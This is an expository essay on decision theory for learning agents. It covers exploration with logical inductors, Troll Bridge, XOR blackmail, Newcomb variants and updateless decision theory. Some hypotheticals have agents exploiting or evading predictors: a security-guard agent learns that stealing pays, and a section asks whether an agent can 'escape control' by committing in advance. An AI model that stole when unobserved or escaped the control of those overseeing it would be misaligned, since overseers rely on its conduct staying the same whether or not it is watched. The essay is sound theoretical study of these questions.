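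The agent faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly, getting a utility of 0.5 for taking the $5 and 1 for taking the $10. In each round, it takes the bill with the higher expected utility according to the inductor. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets heavily enough to keep the inductor's estimate at 0.5 for the $5, which is correct, and at 0 for the $10, which is wrong. The bets about the $10 are conditional, so the market cancels them if the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent takes the $5, so the trader loses nothing, and the same thing happens in the next round.

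A reader asked whether it would help to make the inductor give every action at least a small probability. The researcher Sam Eisenstat replied that it wouldn't, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10.

If the agent explores by taking the $10 in 1% of rounds, it takes it about 100 times in 10,000 rounds. Each time, the trader loses its bets that the $10 would be worthless. The trader eventually runs short of money, and better-informed traders push the expected utility of the $10 up to 1. From then on, the agent takes the $10 except when it is exploring.

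*Passing troll bridge* points out a gap in Garrabrant's example. If someone proves that the $10 is worth $10, even a small trader can bet enough on it to overwhelm the rich one, because the market limits traders only by what they could lose. Eisenstat also notes that an inductor that gives proved statements a probability of 1 would solve this problem. But he treats the example as a stand-in for harder decisions, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. In those cases, there is no proof to end the rich trader's influence.

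### Why the agent must not see it coming

Demski and Garrabrant add that exploration works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could believe that the $10 is worth $10 when it explores and nothing when it doesn't. Exploring would confirm the first belief but never test the second.

An agent can explore at times it can't predict, even without a source of random numbers. Suppose a sentence states that its own probability is below 1%, and the agent explores whenever the sentence is true. If the inductor's probability for the sentence stayed clearly below 1%, the sentence would always be true, and traders could profit by betting on it, which would raise the probability. If the probability stayed clearly above 1%, the sentence would always be false, and bets against it would lower the probability. So the probability stays close to 1%, and the agent explores in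 about 1% of rounds. Neither the inductor nor any other predictor with similar computing power can predict which rounds these will be.

Garrabrant's agent uses a simpler rule, which is to take any action it assigns a probability below ε. Under this probabilistic chicken rule, or p-chicken, an agent that is too confident it will take one action takes a different one.

### The cost of trying everything

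*Musings on Exploration* lists actions that no agent should explore, such as launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting its own source code with random bits. An agent with a 0.1% chance of taking one of these actions at each decision would have a 99% chance of taking it within 5,000 decisions.

A commenter on that post thinks the danger is smaller than it looks, because an agent with a logical inductor can learn from simpler agents. An agent with a brain of size 10^1000 can simulate one with a brain of size 10^999 in the same situation and see what happens. The post's author replied that the standard design still explores forever.

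*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* prefers an agent that experiments only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. That would avoid many disasters, but it could leave a false belief untested. An agent that starts out convinced that any departure from its routine will be catastrophic will never think an experiment worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses such "dogmatic beliefs" in agents that model themselves as part of the world. These agents may find the beliefs even harder to escape, because they treat their own actions as evidence about what kind of world they are in. How to make them explore reliably is still an open problem.

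### The security guard

Even safe exploration shows the agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. She is an excellent judge of character, or perhaps she can read the agent's source code. Everyone in this world is an epsilon-explorer, so she can't insist on an applicant that never acts at random.

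Suppose a night's work pays $200 and the guard could steal goods worth $1,000. A guard that steals at random on one night in a thousand still gets the job, because the interviewer can't foresee the theft or doesn't think a single theft is worth punishing. On that night, the guard makes $1,200 instead of $200, so it learns that stealing is worth an extra $1,000. But if it therefore starts stealing every night, the interviewer will foresee the thefts and won't hire it.

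The guard's figures are accurate, and an unexpected theft does bring in $1,000. The agent goes wrong when it uses this figure to decide what to do habitually, because the interviewer can predict its habits.

### A reward for being expected to take the $5

Garrabrant turned the same difficulty into a small calculation. The agent again takes 5 or 10, but its utility is now

(A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000,

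where A is the number it takes and P(A = 5) is the probability its own logical inductor gives to its taking 5. The agent gets a little more for taking 10, and much more for being expected to take 5. An agent that reliably took 5 would get about (5 + 100) / 1000 = 0.105. One that reliably took 10 would get about (10 + 0) / 1000 = 0.010.

Suppose the agent takes its less usual action in 1% of rounds in order to explore.

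| Agent's habit | P(A = 5) | Utility if it takes 5 | Utility if it takes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Taking 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

The agent does almost ten times better if its habit is to take 5. But it will abandon that habit if it has it:

1. While the agent usually takes 5, it gets 0.104 in most rounds.
2. Occasionally it explores by taking 10. The inductor didn't foresee this, so P(A = 5) is still 0.99, and the agent gets 0.109.
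3. The agent learns that 10 is worth 0.005 more than 5, and starts to take 10 on purpose.
4. The inductor notices the change and lowers P(A = 5), which reduces the utility of both actions equally.
5. The agent now usually takes 10 and gets 0.011. When it explores by taking 5, it gets only 0.006, so it has no reason to go back.

Remembering the earlier rounds in which it got more doesn't help the agent. It can see that it got more then because the inductor gave a high probability to its taking 5. But it can look up the current value of P(A = 5) before it acts, and its choice in this round won't change that value.

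Garrabrant expects the same thing in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent's opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it. If they begin by cooperating, the opponent fails to predict the agent's random defections, so the agent does better when it defects. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up worse off.

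### LIEDT in Newcomb's problem

Garrabrant's agent is a version of LIEDT, which combines a logical inductor with evidential decision theory (EDT). An LIEDT agent explores with a small probability. Otherwise, it uses its inductor to estimate the expected utility of each action conditional on taking it, and takes the action with the highest estimate. EDT agents take only one box in Newcomb's problem, so one might expect LIEDT agents to do the same.

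Suppose box A is worth 1, and box B is worth 10 if it is full. The predictor uses the same logical inductor as the agent. If p is the inductor's probability that the agent will take only box B, she fills box B with probability p. An outline of the proof that LIEDT learns to take both boxes is short:

- Exploration keeps the probability of each choice above zero, so both conditional expectations have a value, and the inductor keeps getting evidence about both.
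- The inductor has access to p, so it learns that taking only box B is worth 10p on average and taking both boxes is worth 10p + 1.
- Taking both is better by 1 whatever p is. Once the inductor's errors are small enough, the agent takes both boxes whenever it isn't exploring.

The predictor then expects the agent to take both boxes, so box B is almost always empty and the agent gets about 1 per round. An agent that reliably took only box B would get about 10.

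As in the tickle defence, the agent learns nothing new about box B from its choice, because it already knows from p everything the predictor knows about its inclinations.

The result changes if the predictor has enough extra computing power to work out when the agent will explore. The agent then gets 10 when it explores by taking only box B and 1 when it takes both, so it learns to take one box. Even an imperfect predictor can produce this result. With these prizes, box B only has to be more than 10 percentage points more likely to be full when the agent takes just that box than when it takes both. In Garrabrant's game, if the predictor foresaw exploration, choosing 5 would be worth 0.105 and choosing 10 would be worth 0.010, so the agent would settle on 5.

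A predictor's overall accuracy can therefore be misleading. If an agent takes both boxes in 99% of rounds, a predictor that always expects it to take both is right 99% of the time. But box B is empty even when the agent explores by taking only that box, so the agent learns that taking only box B earns nothing.

### Troll Bridge

In another version of the Troll Bridge problem, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it is exploring, rather than if arithmetic contains a contradiction. The payoffs are still 1 for crossing safely, 0.5 for staying put and 0 for an explosion.

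An agent that doubts the bridge is safe crosses only when it explores. The bridge explodes every time, so the agent's doubts grow. An agent that starts out expecting more than 0.5 from crossing will cross on purpose, get 1, and keep crossing. Exploration therefore gives the first agent misleading evidence for the mistake it should have corrected.

*Musings on Exploration* argues that this troll is unfair too, because it sabotages randomised trials, which are one of the best ways to identify causes. Someone could design a similar troll for most learning algorithms. Some algorithms add a bonus to an action's score for what they might learn from it, and a troll could blow up the bridge whenever the bonus was large. People might fail as well, if the troll punished anyone who crossed because they felt like trying something unusual.

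The post makes one exception, for Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one of its hypotheses at random, favouring likelier ones, and acts as if it were true. A commenter objected that the agent is still randomising, so the troll still has something to punish. The author replied that the troll relies on the agent having two separate reasons to cross, and a Thompson sampler has only one, but conceded that a modified troll would work. It would blow up the bridge whenever crossing wasn't the action the agent ranked highest overall. For example, an agent that thought the bridge 30% likely to be safe would value crossing at 0.3 and staying at 0.5. It would still cross in 30% of rounds, and the modified troll would blow up the bridge each time.

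*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* agrees that it is unfair to punish only exploration, and suggests two tests for a more serious version of the problem. The agent should fail whatever it believed at first, and it should have had some way to succeed. The simple troll fails the first test because an agent that starts out confident gets across. A stricter troll could blow up the bridge unless the agent had already crossed safely many times. No agent could build up that record, so this version fails the second test. The forum post *Troll Bridge* similarly remarks that an agent does nothing wrong by avoiding fire after being burned every time.

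That post, which credits its results to Eisenstat, describes a version that seems to pass both tests. The agent explores and learns, but it also reasons logically and accepts any proof it finds. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, or if the rules of arithmetic are inconsistent. The agent can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose I have a proof that the bridge will explode if I cross.
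2. I then value crossing at 0 and staying at 0.5, so I won't choose to cross.
3. If I cross anyway, either I am exploring or arithmetic is inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.

The agent can now use Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, to prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It therefore doesn't cross, whatever it believed before. According to *Troll Bridge*, an LIEDT agent might cross safely for a long time, then find this proof and never choose to cross again.

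Some commenters defend the agent, saying that, given how it works, it is right to think it would cross only if something had gone wrong. The post's reply is that the agent should be weighing a risk but isn't. Even if an explosion were worth 0.499999, barely less than staying put, the agent would still refuse to cross, because it is certain that the bridge would explode. It is certain only because it would accept a proof that the bridge would explode.

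*passing troll bridge* tries to fix this by changing the inductor. The argument works only if the agent believes a proof as soon as it appears. If the market limits the size of each trader's bets, a proof can't change the price so abruptly, and a rich trader who is confident about the bridge can keep the agent crossing. The case for this fix depends on an unproved but plausible claim about gamblers with unequal bankrolls, and on news of safe crossings and explosions arriving without bias. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* criticizes this kind of solution as unprincipled, because making the agent follow logic more closely would improve its beliefs but worsen its decision.

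### Reinforcement learners

Most artificial agents that learn by trial and error don't prove theorems about themselves. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) studies a common kind of reinforcement learner, which estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's environments, the reward can depend on both the agent's action and its policy, which is the set of probabilities with which it takes each action in each situation.

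One of their examples is a self-driving car whose makers choose at random whether it drives carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is. The experiment may well show that the car should drive carefully, because fewer accidents make up for the longer journeys. But if the makers sell many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn to cut in front of them. The journeys then become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

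Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, which means, as in Jeffrey's ratification, that every action the learner takes is the best one given that policy. If another action were better, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would change its policy. The result assumes that the learner explores enough for its estimates to become accurate, and that it eventually takes only the actions that look best.

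In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets an average of 10p when it takes one box and 10p + 5 when it takes both. Its overall average is 5 + 5p, so the best policy is to always take one box and get 10. But for any fixed p, taking both boxes is worth 5 more. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to take both and get 5, so a learner of this kind can never settle on the best policy.

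A ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change smoothly with the policy. The proof uses a generalisation of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the theorem Grunberg and Modigliani used for public forecasts. But the learner may never reach such a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where it predicts he will be. Death can predict his probabilities but not the result of a coin toss, so his best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the only ratifiable policy. An epsilon-exploring learner always strongly favours whichever city currently looks better, so it can never settle on equal chances.

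Other learners vary their choices more gradually, taking an action more often the better it looks. In simulations of a version where going to Aleppo is still worth something if Death is there, these learners reliably found the best policy, as long as they reduced their randomness slowly. But they didn't settle on a policy in simulations of a kind of rock-paper-scissors where losing is ten times as bad as winning is good and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. Epsilon-exploring learners kept switching between moves in this game, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that neither kind of learner ever settles in it, but they haven't proved this.

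In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies instead of single actions. When it can't assign probabilities to some possibilities, it judges each policy by the worst of them. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with the prizes of 1 and 10 used above and a predictor that reads the agent's policy with accuracy α. Switching from always taking both boxes to always taking one raises the chance that box B is full by 2α − 1. The switch is worthwhile if 10 × (2α − 1) is more than 1, which means an accuracy above 55%. The agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. Aryal and colleagues had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it didn't have to discover them by exploring.

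## What happens when the predictor decides what an exploring agent gets to see?

The interviewer in the security-guard example responds to the guard's habits, but the guard still sees what each theft brings in. A predictor who controls what an agent observes can interfere with the agent's learning. She can let the agent face a decision only when its reaction suits her, so the agent learns about that decision from a biased sample.

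Reinforcement learning usually ignores this possibility. Aryal and colleagues note that it assumes an environment whose behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's policy. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues instead consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments. A logical inductor can reflect on itself to some extent. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it comes to have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities. But Demski found that agents built on a logical inductor can pay the XOR blackmailer round after round.

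### Learning from random experiments

The LIEDT agent judges an action by all the rounds in which it takes that action. Demski compares it with LICDT, which combines a logical inductor with causal decision theory (CDT) and uses only the rounds in which it takes the action as an experiment. If U is utility and A is the agent's action, the two agents give action a these values:

- LIEDT: E(U | A = a)
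- LICDT: E(U | A = a, and the agent is exploring)

When it isn't exploring, each agent takes the action with the highest value.

LICDT relies on the same idea as a randomised medical trial. If doctors give a drug to every patient who asks for it, those patients may recover more often only because they were healthier to begin with. If the doctors instead toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, the choice doesn't depend on the patient's health, so a large difference in recovery must come from the drug. An agent's deliberate choices may likewise be correlated with things they don't cause. Its experiments seem less likely to have this problem, because the inductor can't predict them. LICDT should therefore learn only what its actions cause and, like a CDT agent, refuse to pay in XOR blackmail.

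### The letter filters the evidence

In Demski's repeated version, each round has a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the agent 2. The agent can't predict the disasters, but a researcher can. She can also predict the agent perfectly, including its experiments. If there is a disaster or the agent would pay, but not both, she sends the agent a letter asking for 1.

Demski proved that LICDT learns to pay whenever it receives a letter and isn't exploring. The proof takes three steps:

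1. If the agent receives a letter and pays as an experiment, there is no disaster, so it loses 1.
2. If it receives a letter and refuses as an experiment, there is a disaster, so it loses 2.
3. The inductor learns both figures, and the agent prefers to lose 1.

Suppose the agent starts out refusing. In 1% of rounds it would pay as an experiment if a letter came, and in another 1% it would refuse as an experiment. Over a million rounds, it can expect roughly the following:

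| What the agent would do with a letter | Rounds | Letters that arrive | Loss when a letter arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse by choice | 980,000 | 9,800, all with a disaster | 2 |
| Refuse as an experiment | 10,000 | 100, all with a disaster | 2 |
| Pay as an experiment | 10,000 | 9,900, none with a disaster | 1 |

The agent was ready to test refusing in 10,000 rounds. In the 9,900 rounds without a disaster, it would have learned that refusing costs nothing. But the researcher foresaw the refusal and sent no letter, so those tests never happened. If she had sent letters at random, the agent would have lost 0.02 on average by refusing and 1.02 by paying.

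She could make a sugar pill look like a perfect medicine in the same way. Suppose doctors give the pill to half of 20,000 people, chosen by coin toss, and 1% of each half fall ill. Someone then passes on only the records of people who took the pill and stayed well, and of people who didn't take it and fell ill. The doctors see 9,900 healthy people who took the pill and 100 sick people who didn't, so the comparison is no longer fair even though the pill was assigned at random.

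Once LICDT starts paying, its average loss rises from about 0.03 a round to about 1. Letters now arrive in 98% of rounds instead of 2%. The agent keeps paying because it only compares paying with refusing once it has a letter, so the number of letters doesn't enter the comparison. Its experiments also give the same results as before, with a loss of 1 for each of the 9,900 payments and 2 for each of the 100 refusals.

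### What if the researcher can't foresee the experiments?

Suppose the researcher knows the agent's habit but can't tell when it will explore. If the agent usually refuses, it gets letters only when there is a disaster, and paying as an experiment raises its loss from 2 to 3. If it usually pays, it gets letters only when there is no disaster, and it loses nothing by refusing as an experiment. Either way, LICDT learns to refuse.

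LIEDT learns the same thing. Demski says that the two agents behave alike in Newcomb's problem as well:

| | Predictor can't foresee experiments | Predictor is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both agents take both boxes | Both agents take one box |
| XOR blackmail | Both agents refuse | Both agents pay |

He proves that LIEDT takes both boxes when the predictor uses the agent's own inductor, and that LICDT pays a perfect blackmailer. He states the general pattern without a full proof. For these learning agents, the outcome in both problems depends on how much the predictor knows, even though EDT and CDT are supposed to disagree in them.

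The agents behave alike because, once an agent has a habit, it takes the other action only as an experiment. LIEDT and LICDT therefore learn about that action from the same rounds. They can still disagree about the habitual action, but only if that action has different results when the agent takes it as an experiment. Demski proved that the agents end up behaving the same way when utility depends only on the action and no two actions are equally good. He conjectured something similar for problems where the payoff also depends smoothly on the probabilities the inductor gives the agent's actions, but couldn't prove it.

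Between these extremes, the agent may not settle into either habit. Suppose the researcher foresees half of the experiments and otherwise expects the agent to follow its habit. An LICDT agent that usually refuses will find that, when it gets a letter, it loses 1.02 on average if it pays as an experiment and 2 if it refuses, so it will start paying. Once it usually pays, it will find that it loses 0.02 on average if it refuses and 1 if it pays, so it will start refusing again. With a 1% chance of disaster, this cycle occurs whenever the researcher foresees between 1% and 99% of the experiments. Paying is a stable habit only if she foresees more than 99% of them. Bell and colleagues found that some of their reinforcement learners similarly failed to settle.

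### Refusing because it expects to pay

In a later comment, Demski pointed out that LICDT and LIEDT can mostly escape the blackmailer if they explore by p-chicken, though he thinks they escape for a terrible reason. Under p-chicken, an agent that is too sure it will take an action must take a different one.

Suppose ε is 5%, so an agent that is more than 95% sure it will pay must refuse. Disasters now happen in only 0.1% of rounds. The agent has learned that letters cost 1 if it pays and 2 if it refuses, so it pays whenever the rule allows. If its confidence simply follows the share of past letters it has paid, events go as follows:

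1. After paying many letters, the agent becomes more than 95% sure that it would pay the next one. The rule would now make it refuse.
2. The researcher foresees this and sends no letter unless there is a disaster. Without a letter, the agent has nothing to respond to, and its confidence doesn't change.
3. When a disaster comes, so does a letter. The agent refuses, and its confidence falls.
4. Once its confidence is low enough, it is free to pay again. The researcher sends letters, the agent pays them, and its confidence climbs back to 95%.

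To keep the share at 95%, the agent has to refuse one letter for every 19 it pays. It can refuse a letter only when there is a disaster, which happens about once in 1,000 rounds. It therefore pays in at most about 19 of every 1,000 rounds, or 1.9%.

The same limit can be worked out for any disaster rate d. Let x be the share of all rounds in which the agent pays a letter and r the share in which it refuses one. Since every refused letter comes with a disaster, r is at most d. In the long run, the agent can't pay more than 1 − ε of its letters, because it would learn that it does so and the rule would then make it refuse. This gives

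x / (x + r) ≤ 1 − ε,

and therefore

x ≤ r(1 − ε)/ε ≤ d(1 − ε)/ε.

Inferring how sure the agent is that it will pay from how often it pays relies on the inductor being well calibrated. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if an inductor keeps giving about 80% to statements in a sequence, about 80% of those statements are true in the long run, provided the share settles. Demski sketches an argument for a simpler result, that the agent pays in less than a fraction ε of all rounds if disasters are much rarer than exploration. He warns that the analysis is more complicated for other ways of exploring.

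The agent in this example loses up to 0.021 a round, including the disasters. An agent that always paid would lose 1.001, and one that always refused would lose 0.002. So p-chicken prevents most of the loss from always paying, but the agent may still lose about ten times as much as it would by always refusing. The protection also gets weaker as the agent explores less. If ε falls to 1%, the agent may pay in up to 9.9% of rounds, and if ε falls to 0.1%, in almost all of them. Learning agents commonly explore less as they gain experience, which here would make them easier to blackmail.

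Demski calls the agent's reason for refusing "bonkers". The agent refuses only when it is too sure that it will pay, not because it has learned that refusing is the better policy. It still thinks that paying is better, and most of its refusals happen only in the researcher's predictions. Demski's theorem about LICDT still holds, because it covers only rounds in which the agent isn't exploring, and a refusal that the rule imposes counts as exploration.

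### Full boxes stop appearing

The same rule makes the agent do badly in the transparent Newcomb problem. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, would leave the $1,000 in box A. Suppose her predictions are always correct and the agent is initially inclined to leave the $1,000.

Every time the agent sees a full box, it takes only that box, so it becomes more confident that it responds to full boxes this way. Once its confidence passes 95%, the rule would make it take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty. The agent learns nothing from an empty box about how it would respond to a full one, so its confidence stays above 95% and the box stays empty.

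This can happen quickly. If the agent started at 50% and estimated its chance of taking one box as (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n full boxes, it would pass 95% after the nineteenth and never see another full one. A logical inductor may take longer, but Demski argues, again only in a sketch, that it ends up in the same position. If it saw full boxes infinitely often, its confidence would have to approach 100%, which the rule doesn't allow, so it can see only finitely many.

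In both problems, the predictor mostly shows the agent something when the agent will respond as she requires, and p-chicken stops the agent from being sure that it will respond that way. This helps against the blackmailer, because an agent that would refuse gets fewer letters, but it hurts in the transparent Newcomb problem, because an agent that would take both boxes doesn't get the million. The rule works the same way whether being predictable hurts or helps the agent.

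The harm is also more complete than the help. Occasionally a disaster leads to a letter that the blackmailed agent refuses, which lowers its confidence. In the Newcomb case nothing lowers the agent's confidence, because a perfect predictor never shows a full box when the agent is going to take both. The limit d(1 − ε)/ε also applies here if d is the share of rounds in which the agent sees a full box and takes both. That share is zero, so the long-run share of rounds with a full box is also zero.

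Occasional mistakes by the predictor wouldn't help the agent. If she sometimes left the million and the agent then took both boxes, its confidence would fall. But it would also see that taking both had brought it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, and would start taking both by choice.

Demski remarks that other ways of exploring do only a little better. Suppose the agent would normally take both boxes, but in 1% of rounds it takes only box B as an experiment, however sure it is of its habit. The predictor foresees these rounds and fills the box, so the agent gets $1,000,000 in each of them, but in the other rounds the box is empty. The agent never takes both boxes when B is full, so it never tests its belief that doing so would bring $1,001,000. It therefore keeps preferring to take both when B is full, and because of this preference the predictor usually leaves B empty.

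### The law of logical causality

Demski connects these results to a principle he calls the "law of logical causality". Under this law, an agent must treat an event as an effect of its action if learning that the event happened would change the probability the agent gives to that action. He proposed the law as part of an attempt to find conditions under which EDT and CDT lead to the same choices.

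The law builds on the tickle defence. If an agent knows its own inclinations, it would learn nothing more about whether it will smoke from finding out that it has the smoking lesion, so the law doesn't count the lesion as an effect of smoking. But the agent would learn something about its own action from a perfect predictor's prediction. Under the law, a CDT agent therefore treats the prediction as an effect of its choice and takes only one box in Newcomb's problem.

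The tickle defence can apply even if the agent doesn't know exactly what it will do. In Demski's example, you play rock-paper-scissors against an equally clever friend. As soon as you lean towards one move, you have a reason to switch, so you can know how evenly balanced your choice is without knowing which move you will make. Knowing the state of your deliberation is enough to make the friend's prediction uninformative, if the friend knows no more about it than you do.

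The law has an odd consequence when the agent's body can interfere with its decision. Suppose the lesion made people's hands reach for a cigarette after they had decided not to smoke. An agent that already knew its own decision would then still change its probability of smoking on learning that it had the lesion. Demski accepts that the lesion might then count as an effect of smoking, even though the lesion came first.

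In XOR blackmail, an agent that follows the law pays. If it learned, while holding a letter, that there was no disaster, it would become certain that it was going to pay. Under the law, it therefore treats the disaster as something its payment can prevent. But disasters happen in 1% of rounds whatever the agent's policy is. They correlate with its action only in rounds when a letter arrives, because the researcher chooses which rounds those are.

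LICDT follows the law because it treats its experiments as randomised trials. If the agent assumes that nothing already in place can be correlated with its experiments, it must count anything correlated with them as an effect. It can then never discover that something might know more about its actions than it does and still be outside its control. The assumption fails here because the researcher knows when the agent will explore and what it will then do. She can therefore make the experiments correlate with any fact she knows in advance by choosing when to send a letter.

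Treating a correlation as an effect works in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, because the contents of the box vary with the prediction. In XOR blackmail, only the letter varies with the prediction. LICDT can't learn this difference by comparing the results of its experiments in rounds with letters, because in both problems one action is always followed by a better result than the other.

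Demski says the law is rough and badly needs formalising. A reader asked how it applies to the Troll Bridge problem, where it seems to make the agent treat even the consistency of arithmetic as an effect of crossing the bridge. Demski agreed that this gets the agent into trouble, and suspected that Troll Bridge lies outside the cases where the law can be justified. He later added the condition that the environment must not respond differently to an action because it is an experiment. This rules out trolls that punish exploration, but not the blackmailer, who treats an experimental refusal the same as a deliberate one.

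## Can an agent settle its responses in advance and escape control?

A truthful predictor can tell an agent only what the agent's reactions make true, so an agent that chooses its reactions in advance also chooses what the predictor can tell it.

In the game described earlier, a predictor announces A or B. The agent gets 3 for doing A after "A", 1 for doing B after "B", and 0 if its action doesn't match the announcement. An agent that always does as predicted gets only 1 if the predictor prefers B. An agent that decides beforehand to do A whatever she announces gets 3, because a truthful predictor must then announce "A".

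A predictor who makes mistakes will sometimes announce "B" anyway. If she does so with probability q, the agent that always does A gets 3(1 − q) on average, or 2.7 if she is wrong 10% of the time. The conforming agent still gets 1, because it makes her announcement come true, so always doing A is better as long as q is below two thirds.

This calculation assumes that she prefers B. If she prefers A, the conforming agent gets 3 every time, while an agent that always does A can't do better and does worse when she makes a mistake. If h is the chance that she prefers B, conforming earns 3 − 2h on average, so always doing A is better only if her error rate q is below 2h/3. An agent that doesn't know which she prefers, and sets h at one half, should commit to A only if she is wrong less than a third of the time.

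### Choosing a policy before the message arrives

Updateless decision theory (UDT) turns this kind of planning into a general rule. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai described the theory in August 2009, before it was named, in the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which must choose an output given its own source code and a string of bits that records all its memories and sensory data.

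McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a compact version of the procedure. Before it receives any input, the algorithm calculates the expected utility of every response policy f:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E).

The sum runs over the possible courses of events E. U(E) is the utility of E, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f. The algorithm picks the policy with the highest total. When an input arrives, it does what that policy prescribes, without calculating any more expected utilities.

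EDT and CDT agents wait for the message and then look for the best action. Soares and Fallenstein explain why choosing a whole policy can't do worse. One available policy is to do whatever looks best after each message, so an agent that chooses among policies can always imitate one that waits, while an agent that waits can't follow every policy the other could choose.

The two methods often agree. If the chance of hearing each message is the same under every policy, and the reaction to one message doesn't affect what happens after another, the best policy is just the best reaction to each message. The gambler should treat the tipster's forecasts about the horse this way. The methods differ when an agent's reaction to a message affects how likely it is to hear that message. In XOR blackmail, a UDT agent compares the two policies as they looked before any letter came, and refuses to pay. It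 can safely open the letter, so it doesn't need to avoid information.

### Keeping a secret

To choose a policy, an agent has to think about situations it isn't in. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "observation counterfactual" for imagining what the world would be like if the agent had observed something else. Their example is a card game in which the agent isn't told any prediction.

Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. A proper scoring rule gives Bob a reason to state what he believes. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

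Suppose Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, the best possible result. But if her policy is to show Low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is High, so he says 1 and she loses $1. This policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob learns nothing and says one half, so she loses 25 cents whichever card she has.

UDT therefore recommends never showing the card, even when it is Low. Alice gives up 25 cents with a Low card to save 75 cents with a High one. The same policy wins when the odds are uneven. If the chance of a High card is h, showing Low cards costs h dollars on average and never showing costs h², which is always less. The advantage comes from the squared penalty, since both policies would cost h if Alice lost p dollars instead of p².

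It also matters that Bob understands her strategy. If he naively said one half whenever he saw no card, she would lose nothing when she showed a Low card and 25 cents when she hid a High one. Always showing Low cards would then cost her only 12.5 cents on average, so hiding them would be a mistake.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging, a problem Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for some money. If it lands heads, she gives the agent a much larger sum, provided she predicts the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that has seen tails gains nothing by paying, but before the toss it would have wanted to be an agent that pays.

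### Leaving money in plain sight

In the transparent Newcomb problem, a UDT agent compares what it could do on seeing the million. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent takes the $1,000 whenever box B is empty. The two policies have these expected payoffs:

- Leave the $1,000 if B is full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Take both boxes if B is full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

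The agent therefore leaves the $1,000. It would do so for any predictor who is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach the same verdict with functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. Their preferred version also chooses whole policies. They argue that an agent should act as it would have bound itself to act. EDT and CDT agents with advance notice of the problem would bind themselves to leave the $1,000. An agent that leaves it anyway gets the same benefit without advance notice or a means of binding itself.

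Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the problem to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a ride if it will pay her $1,000 in the city. She can't enforce the promise, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, an EDT or CDT agent would see nothing to gain by paying, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and she leaves it behind. In both problems, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the desert case's moral overtones or its vivid picture of death explain the difference.

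### Refusing to pay one dollar

Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls FDT's recommendations in such cases "insane" in his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his main example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone else.

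Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay the blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed in the first place. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." The same objection applies to the small game. If a predictor mistakenly announces "B", an agent that still does A gets 0 when it knows it could get 1.

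The philosopher William MacAskill devised a harsher case. A long-dead predictor left two transparent boxes, and the agent must take one. Taking the right-hand box causes a minor inconvenience. The left-hand box contains a bomb only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing a bomb there, would take the right-hand one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. Before seeing the boxes, an agent might well choose the policy of taking the left-hand box, accepting the tiny risk to avoid the inconvenience. If it then sees a bomb there, following the policy means burning to death.

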